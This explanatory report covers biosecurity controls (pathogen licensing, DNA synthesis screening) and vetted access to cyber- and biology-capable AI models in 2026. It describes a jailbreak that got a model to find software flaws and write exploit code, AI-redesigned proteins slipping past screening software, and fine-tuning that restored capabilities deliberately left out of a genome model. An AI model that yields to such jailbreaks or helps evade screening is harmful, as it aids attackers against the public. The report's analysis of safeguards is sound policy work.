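A records check finds only what somebody has already recorded. It can expose a false identity, since fingerprints stay the same when a name changes, and it would probably have stopped Harris, whose laboratory did not exist. It also finds convictions and known links to terrorist groups. But it cannot detect a plan that an applicant has told nobody about. It also cannot detect a change of mind after approval, and the next routine search may be up to three years away.

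In 2009, after the accusation against Ivins, the NSABB considered a national scheme for closer psychological screening and advised against it. It had found little evidence that such schemes could predict who would become dangerous. Would-be attackers are so rare that almost everyone a stricter test flagged would be harmless.

Laboratories therefore also rely on controls that work regardless of a person's intentions. Under a two-person rule, nobody may handle the agent alone, and each person must understand the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. An attacker needs an accomplice or an inattentive partner. The rule makes night and weekend work more expensive and puts a second person at risk of exposure to the pathogen.

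Entry logs record who was in the laboratory and when. They may deter someone who expects to face questions, but otherwise they prevent an attack only if somebody reads them in time. At Fort Detrick, the entry records became evidence years after the 2001 anthrax letters were mailed.

Inventories are less effective at revealing theft of bacteria than theft of uranium. A nuclear plant can detect a loss by weighing its uranium, but someone can take a trace of bacteria from a vial, put the vial back and grow as much as they want elsewhere, and the freezer count will still be right. The counts are also often wrong. In 2009 Fort Detrick stopped most of its research to check its freezers and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database. That same year, the National Research Council advised against counting vials as a routine security measure because it thought the counts were unreliable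 and likely to give a false sense of security. It preferred controls on who can reach the stocks.

Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts to the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024. One laboratory later found its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the list. These explanations are probably right, but a careful thief would try to make a theft look like a record-keeping error.

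Authorities can't apply any of these controls to a laboratory they don't know about. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed laboratories in the United States have operated until someone discovered them by accident. Licensed work can also go badly wrong, as when the Defense Department spent years unknowingly shipping live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad.

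The programme reports that since 2003 work with select agents in its laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no known illness among the public. That is a good safety record, but it is weaker evidence that the programme prevents deliberate attacks, which were already very rare before it existed.

### What licensing costs research

Licensing slows ordinary research. Registered laboratories needed federal approval for 960 changes to their registrations in 2024, and more than half of these were changes to their planned work. The 2010 order that created Tier 1 acknowledged a concern that the cost and complexity of the rules could discourage legitimate work.

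Dias and colleagues tried to measure the laws' effect on research in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (PNAS, 2010). They studied the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, for comparison. Both fields grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and collaboration between institutions. The researchers had expected work to concentrate in a few large centres, but it did not. However, authors came and went faster than in the comparison field, and American anthrax researchers who did not need live, virulent bacteria worked less with foreign colleagues.

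The biggest effect was that research on these agents became roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by papers published per million dollars of funding.

The laws probably account for only part of that increase. Funding rose steeply after the anthrax letters, and some of it probably went to buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which produce few papers for the money. New grants also take years to produce papers. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the cost of licensing than to an estimate of it. Even so, the field kept growing under the rules, which it could not have done under a ban. By contrast, US government pauses on some research with altered viruses stopped careful scientists as well as careless ones.

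The number of registered institutions has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 have withdrawn over the decade. This helps security in one way, because fewer freezers hold dangerous agents, but it also leaves fewer laboratories with the experience to work on a vaccine or treatment in an emergency.

### Screening orders for DNA

The Select Agent Program regulates people who obtain a pathogen from an existing stock, but somebody who can build a virus from its genetic sequence doesn't need one. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* notes that scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can reconstruct viruses from synthetic DNA. The law still applies to a select agent made this way, but the authorities may never learn that it exists. The best chance of detecting it is when the person orders the DNA.

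In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes from inside the industry how synthesis companies screen orders. When a customer sends a sequence, the company compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a researcher who wants to make one protein from the smallpox virus. The sequence is already public, so the researcher can copy it into an order form. A vaccine laboratory might have a good reason to order it, and the customer check is meant to distinguish that laboratory from customers who have no such reason.

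The check covers both the sequence and the customer, because a match to a pathogen doesn't prove bad intent and a respectable customer can still order a dangerous sequence. Like the FBI's check, the customer check will normally pass a licensed scientist with a plausible project, even one who intends harm.

How closely a company screens DNA orders depends partly on the length of sequence it compares. Under the 2024 US framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, companies checked stretches of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and this minimum was due to drop in October 2026. A long minimum lets someone order a dangerous gene in pieces too short to trigger a check. A shorter minimum catches more of these pieces but also flags more harmless DNA, because short stretches are more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance.

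Benchtop synthesisers let customers make DNA in their own laboratories without ordering it from a company. A manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but not what the buyer or a later owner will make with it. Effective control therefore requires the machine to screen each sequence before making it.

### The rules in late 2026

Nucleic acid screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a paper listed by RAND, traces the policy from official guidance in 2010 to a condition on federal funding under President Biden. President Trump ordered a replacement for the Biden policy in May 2025.

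The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesis machines, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, which must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for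 up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Lone attackers, whom the policy most needs to stop, are unlikely to hold federal grants, so it is unlikely to bind them directly.

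Biosecurity researchers welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but listed gaps in it, in comments to the journal *Science* reported by a Chinese news article, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but that somebody could still order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said it leaves out benchtop machines already in use, since manufacturers can decide whether to buy them back. She added that a pathogen's DNA can be altered in other ways, without making it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

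Only a law can require everyone to screen. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would do this, and California has considered its own bill. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening. Many of the companies that would have to obey such a law also want it. Gammack explains that screening costs money and delays orders, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale.

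Britain has guidance on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids but does not require screening. DSIT, the government's science and technology department, sets out what it expects of suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop machines in *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). By August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. One option was to amend existing laws to make suppliers establish that customers are legitimate and report suspicious orders.

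The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the EU member states adopt it.

Screening in one country does little if a buyer can order from another. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want to sell in the United States would have to meet them. Those rules would not give a supplier that sells only to its neighbours a reason to screen.

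### Does the screening work?

With the FBI's approval, Esvelt and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well DNA suppliers screen orders, and reported the results in 2024. They ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The buyer was a real biosecurity organisation, which may have reassured some suppliers. But it did no laboratory work, so suppliers that checked their customer carefully should have questioned the order.

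That was a test of the old, mostly voluntary system. The new American policy addresses part of the problem by having NIST run similar tests on suppliers.

Newly designed sequences are harder to catch because most screening looks for a resemblance to something already known. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences changed but their function might survive. Some of the designs got past the screening software. The software's makers had fixes in place before the study came out, Hindustan Times reports, but the improved software still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers tested the designs only on computers and did not show that any of the proteins would be harmful. The quick improvement in the software is encouraging, provided that the people who find the next weakness also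 report it privately.

Good screening software only helps if companies use it. By 2030, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Just meeting the first target would still leave large gaps. If one supplier in five doesn't screen, a buyer who tries five at random has about a two in three chance of reaching at least one that doesn't (1 − 0.8^5). But each attempt at a supplier that does screen may be reported to the police. The attacker also may not know which suppliers to avoid, so Monrad and colleagues want companies and governments to keep that information vague. Screening would then still deter people for whom one failed attempt means arrest, but it is much weaker against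 a patient buyer who already knows which supplier doesn't screen.

### Limiting data and design tools to vetted researchers

AI tools can now help design biological sequences as well as explain how to work with them. Hindustan Times reports that on 6 August 2026, *Science* published work in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses might become treatments, but similar methods could one day apply to viruses that infect people. Some researchers therefore want to restrict the tools or their training data.

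*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes sorting biological data into levels by how much it could add to an AI model's dangerous abilities. Most data would stay open, but only vetted researchers could use the most sensitive kinds, such as measurements of how particular mutations make a virus spread more easily. This resembles the Select Agent Program's legitimate need test, applied to data instead of physical samples.

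The comparison does not hold for public data, because nobody can recall the virus sequences that researchers have been publishing for decades, whereas a laboratory can destroy its plague bacteria. Restrictions would have to apply mainly to new results, before anyone posts them, and would gain time only where the public data are not already good enough.

Governments have so far concentrated on protecting data from theft and misuse. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports new guidance for the country's major holders of genomic data. The Straits Times reported that ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and genome research institutions. In the United States, The Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a bill that would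 treat genetic data systems as critical infrastructure, which would help protect them from hackers but wouldn't determine which scientists should have access.

Vetted access to the tools exists mainly where a company runs the model on its own computers. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), will get special access to OpenAI and Anthropic models for work on detecting diseases and developing vaccines.

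Many specialised biological AI models are free to download, and few have documented safeguards. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) cites a February 2026 count by Epoch AI, in which only 3.2 per cent of 1,196 models had them. About one in five of the models was adapted from an existing one, so a missing safeguard in one model can carry over to others.

One safeguard for such models is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues tested whether further training could undo this exclusion. They trained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting related sequences that it had not seen. It also became able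 to recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, though only modestly better than chance. The model was still a poor guide for designing a virus, but the exclusion had only delayed the capability until someone with the data and some skill in machine learning restored it.

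## How do AI developers and governments decide who may use a restricted model?

In a *trusted-access programme*, an AI developer gives vetted users a model, or functions of one, that it withholds from the public. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch every request, whereas a supplier that sends plague bacteria to a scientist cannot see what the scientist does with them. The developer can also give one user more of a capability than another.

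### From application to removal

Anthropic publishes detailed rules for its *Cyber Verification Program*, which had three tiers in early December 2026. Defense Access is for protecting systems, and Red Team Access is for attacking them, with the owner's permission, to find their weaknesses. Specialized Access allows the same kind of attack on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and the systems banks use to pay each other.

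Every applicant starts by proving their identity. An individual must show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and business registration number. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, makes similar checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the scheme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and that OpenAI then added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Like the records check on laboratory staff, these checks can expose a false identity but can't show whether an applicant plans to cause harm.

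The type of organisation matters more in the higher tiers. A firm that tests clients' defences can support its application for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and show a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

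An honest organisation can still be refused access. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed several possible reasons for excluding one, including the risk that someone could legally compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or use it for another purpose.

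Applicants then describe their work and how they will use the model. Approval covers work on their own code and systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission. If its own staff do the work, the clients may receive only finished results that the staff have reviewed. A firm can also apply to offer customers a defensive product built on the model, if those customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Without these limits, each approved firm could supply the model to people nobody has screened.

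An applicant's purpose is the hardest thing to verify. A request to find a flaw in a program and prove that the flaw can be exploited looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Anthropic asks in-house test teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this check relies largely on the applicant's word.

The terms of use give the developer some protection if a customer's assurances turn out to be false. OpenAI allows only defensive and authorised security work, forbids customers from sharing their logins, and requires them to report suspected misuse immediately. If a customer breaks the terms and a third party is harmed, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limit on liability. That gives a large company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it will do little to deter a shell company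 with no assets.

The main advantage of monitoring over a records check is that it continues after approval. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that examine each answer as the model produces it. If they detect a possible violation in a higher-risk case, they can pause the answer while a larger model reads the conversation. Flagged activity can also lead OpenAI to review the whole account. Such a review can reveal a pattern, such as a month of questions about other people's systems, that is harder to explain innocently than a single question about a software flaw.

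A developer can look back over a month of conversations only if it has kept them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default retention period of 30 days for its most capable cyber models. Some customers with confidential data are exempt and can join the programme without any retention, which leaves Anthropic less to search if it becomes suspicious later.

Either company can withdraw access at its sole discretion. If the British government excludes a laboratory worker, the worker can appeal to a special commission, but a security firm that is turned down has to persuade the same company to change its decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

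All these checks fail if someone steals the model's weights, since the thief needs no account. A stolen login is less serious because the developer can cancel it, but until then an outsider has an approved user's access. Anthropic therefore requires customers in the lowest tier to use multi-factor authentication and, at least every seven days, to replace the codes their software uses to log in. From 15 December it will ban long-lived codes and require logins that resist phishing. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

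Customers mostly attest to these measures themselves. The measures protect accounts but not the model's weights, which the developer and any cloud company that runs the model for it have to protect. The programme rules cover customers' security in detail but contain very little about the developer's own.

### Whom the schemes admit

Anthropic's first scheme of this kind was Project Glasswing, which gave an invited group access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The group used it to find and fix software flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. In October Anthropic began accepting applications for its three tiers.

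| Scheme | Who can join | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, with no default limit on users | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that pass a joint review with the US government, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
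| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted companies and security professionals | Its most capable models for defensive and authorised security work |
| OpenAI: government version | Government users and contractors on an approved mission | Defensive work within that mission |

All three Anthropic tiers include the latest Mythos model but differ in how many safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Access to Mythos is therefore no longer limited to a small group. An independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In the spring, CEPS raised concerns about who counts as a defender. Anthropic lets almost any security worker qualify for ordinary defensive work, but few for the most dangerous work.

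Glasswing members moved into the top tier without new approval for current models. If 200 firms each filled 25 places, that tier would have about 5,000 users, fewer than the 8,902 people approved to handle select agents in American laboratories. A group that small would probably include nobody intent on mass destruction, but far more people are tempted to hack for money. If one user in a thousand would use the model to do so, the tier would include about five such users.

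Life-science users have separate schemes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations its ordinary models for work such as vaccine development and genomics. The organisation must have a research purpose that fits its mission. OpenAI also asks whether it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who monitors those threats. It asks to be told of suspected misuse within 24 hours.

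OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a family of specialised models with two access tiers. Discovery covers everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier biology, and only a limited number of organisations can use its newest model. Companies and institutions apply through a business agreement, while academic laboratories without one can apply only if they are at American universities.

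Anthropic opened its most capable models to biologists later than to security teams. In August 2026 it was still sending Fable 5 users' questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. That month it enrolled the first participants in a scheme it was setting up with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

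The Chinese company Z.ai has tried to combine vetting with an open release. In August, The Standard reported that Z.ai would publish GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, but limit its most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Critics said these limits become harder to enforce once people can download a model, alter it or connect it to other tools. If the sensitive functions are in the published weights, Z.ai cannot stop a skilled user from trying to recover them, as researchers did with Evo 2. If Z.ai keeps them in a separate version on its own computers, it can check who uses that version, but the public still has a closely related model to build on. Z.ai objects to restricted access because it leaves a few companies in control of tools that small security teams and open-source developers need.

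### One model, two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners on 9 June 2026. The two differ in their safeguards, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that they use the same underlying model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that check what a user asks for and what the model produces. If they detect a potentially harmful cyber task, they block Fable 5 from answering and pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards, so a vetted security team using it can get answers that Fable 5 users cannot.

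Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With a wide margin, a *jailbreak* (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) may unlock only something that was safe anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak, the worst kind, unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than it gave any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate honest users.

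The public loses very little outside the blocked subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, the later Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The developer can thus sell a model that is nearly as useful while restricting its most dangerous ability. But the public version still has that ability behind its filters, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

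### June 2026

Until the summer, developers decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. The US government tested models before release, but only by agreement with the developers. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that all five leading American developers were giving CAISI early access, and that it had completed more than 40 assessments.

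On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. It also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and could choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

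An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use a role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, as the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over the military use of its models.

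Ten days after the order, the government used a separate, compulsory power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the company received an export control directive on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

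The letter cited national security but gave no details. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Its concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Before release, it had put Fable 5 through thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks, with help from the US government and AISI, and nobody had found a universal one. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent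 process set out in law.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that these were about 100 American organisations and that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to sign off. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline until then, returned worldwide the next day. Most foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5.

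In return, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for security risks and address them, according to a letter from Lutnick that DW described. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and fast warnings about serious jailbreaks. Its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

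OpenAI told the government about its plans to release GPT-5.6 Sol, and officials asked it to begin with a small group. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved the customers one by one.

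OpenAI complied but said this should not become the normal way to release models, because it kept the best tools from the defenders who needed them. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but had not turned them into a complete working attack without help. The public release came on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. But a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had not needed permission.

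The official was right under the executive order. But OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction, because its main rival's two best models had already been offline for two weeks when OpenAI opened its limited preview.

### Was the shutdown justified?

Security experts sharply criticized the government's action. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who teaches at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw any factual basis for the action. Combs reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that at least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director with their concerns. The free-speech group FIRE objected that a few people were gaining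 control of a powerful means of expression without democratic accountability.

David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, partly blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said Amodei came to Washington in April, more or less announced that he had built a cyber weapon, and alarmed everyone. Sacks acknowledged that there was some truth in the warning. Anthropic had told officials its model was too dangerous to release, so it could have expected them to worry when it released a filtered version two months later.

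There is also a reasonable case for a brief suspension. Three days after the release, nobody could be sure how far the bypass went, and officials may have known more than they put in the letter. But the remedy did not fit the stated problem. American criminals can exploit a faulty safeguard too, and nationality is a poor guide to intent. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who already had permission to do what the jailbreak unlocked. The government was also inconsistent about nationality. The New Indian Express reported that OpenAI's approved customers were all based in the United States, but that their overseas employees could use Sol too.

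On the published evidence, the critics were right about this jailbreak, but that doesn't settle what the government should do about a worse one. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score very low on the first measure.

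### A review with unpublished rules

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but did not publish it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objected that outsiders could not tell which models the rules covered or how the government had chosen the approved organisations. She pointed out that export controls on encryption have long used public thresholds, such as key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. The government could likewise publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review without publishing the test.

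Secrecy also affects competition, because a small developer cannot prepare for a test whose threshold it doesn't know. The companies that had read the rules were mainly large ones, and the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right called in September for the framework to be published. The White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

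The government's role has lasted beyond the summer's emergency. As of December 2026, pre-release review is still formally voluntary, but Anthropic examines every new application for its top cyber tier together with the US government. Anthropic gives no target for how long this takes. It says it is working with officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

### How well does the vetting work?

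Outsiders can't tell how well the developers' checks on users work. OpenAI says it expects its checks, alongside its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse considerably but not to prevent all of it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme documents don't give the number of applicants, the share the companies refuse, or how many users they have removed and why. The Federal Select Agent Program, by contrast, reports its approvals and refusals every year.

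The documents also don't mention any case of an approved user misusing a model or leaking access to it. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a developer learns of misuse only if its monitoring detects it or somebody reports it. Customers must report problems to the developer, but the programme terms don't require the developer to tell the public.

Refusal counts alone would not show whether the checks work, since a low refusal rate could mean honest applicants or lax checks. A better test would resemble the one in which Esvelt's team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Investigators could set up fake but plausible security firms, apply for each tier, and publish how many gained access. They could then make suspicious requests from approved accounts and measure how long the developer took to notice. It would also be useful to know how many genuine defenders the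 checks turn away or delay. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says that high demand is making decisions take longer.

Even perfect vetting would cover only the models a developer still controls. Drew Dennison, whose security company Semgrep has access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models, told SC Media in July that such restrictions don't contain the wider risk because they don't affect models people have already downloaded. He added that no open-weight model was then close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months.

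## Which lasting safeguards can be built, and how long do they take?

If other companies match Mythos within a year, vetting its users will protect people for about a year. After that, people will depend on whatever defenders have built in the meantime. Protections can take from a few weeks to more than a decade to put in place.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protections by where they interrupt the path from a capability to the damage it does. A developer creates the capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Screening and licensing act early on this path by controlling who gets the capability. The paper recommends more attention to what society can do after the capability has spread. It calls this adaptation, a term from climate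 policy that covers sea walls but not emissions cuts.

Avoidance measures make the harmful use harder or more costly. Defence measures make it less likely to succeed, and remedies limit the damage if it does.

Suppose a criminal wants an arms manufacturer's secret files on a weapon and has an AI model write spear phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular employees. To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find. To defend against emails that still arrive, it can train staff to recognise them and install software that flags suspicious ones. It can also let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets the files and sells them to a foreign state, false documents that the company planted among the real ones can mislead the buyer. The company's government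 can also give the weapon's engineers good reasons not to work for the buyer, who may be unable to build the weapon from documents alone.

All of these measures work no matter how many people have the AI model, but some will last longer than others. Avoidance measures often depend on keeping something else scarce, as DNA synthesis screening does. A software flaw, once fixed, stays fixed as the number of attackers grows, although better attackers may find other flaws.

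Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as an aid to brainstorming and make no claims about how well particular measures would work. They also give no lead times, which people planning a temporary restriction most need to know. Their historical example is discouraging, because it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after people widely understood its harms. Even when the right response is clear, the people who need to act may not know about it, may lack the money and staff, or may need other countries to act too.

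### Esvelt's programme against pandemics

In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) treats restriction as the first stage of a longer programme. To delay an attack, he wants DNA synthesis screening and a treaty modelled on the nuclear test ban. The treaty would forbid a handful of experiments that can show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He would also make research institutions insure themselves against catastrophes their work makes possible, so that professional risk analysts put a price on the danger. Esvelt thinks these policies would cost governments nothing and barely slow science. Researchers who look for dangerous animal viruses to prevent natural outbreaks would disagree, since the treaty would end part of their work.

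The delay is meant to give countries time to build systems to detect a new virus and block infection. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), which Esvelt co-wrote, describes two kinds of pandemic that could bring down a society. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, the virus is so deadly and contagious that the people who supply food, water, power and policing die or refuse to go to work. In a "Stealth" pandemic, the virus spreads with mild symptoms or none and does its harm years later, as HIV does, so most of humanity could catch it before anybody noticed. Protective equipment is the main defence against a Wildfire pandemic, but in a Stealth pandemic it helps only if someone has already detected the virus.

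### Why a vaccine in 100 days would come too late

Developers can design a genetic vaccine within a day of sequencing a new virus. Testing, approval, manufacturing and delivery take much longer. According to Gopal and colleagues, developing COVID-19 vaccines and getting them to a billion people took 586 days. The US and the G7 now aim to have a vaccine 100 days after scientists sequence a virus. Under its biodefence strategy, the US also aims to make the vaccine widely available to Americans within 130 days.

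Esvelt compares this goal with the spread of the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Scientists in South Africa sequenced it on 11 November 2021. A hundred days later it had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. A vaccine that met the goal would have arrived after hundreds of millions of people had caught the virus, and most of the others would still have been waiting for a dose.

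A deliberate release could be faster. If infections double every three days, one infection grows to about a million in 60 days. An attacker who starts with a thousand infections in several airports skips the first ten doublings and reaches a million in 30 days. The attacker could also release several viruses at once, each of which would need its own vaccine, or alter a virus to evade the vaccines people already have. For some viruses, developers may never find a working vaccine, and they have not yet found one for HIV.

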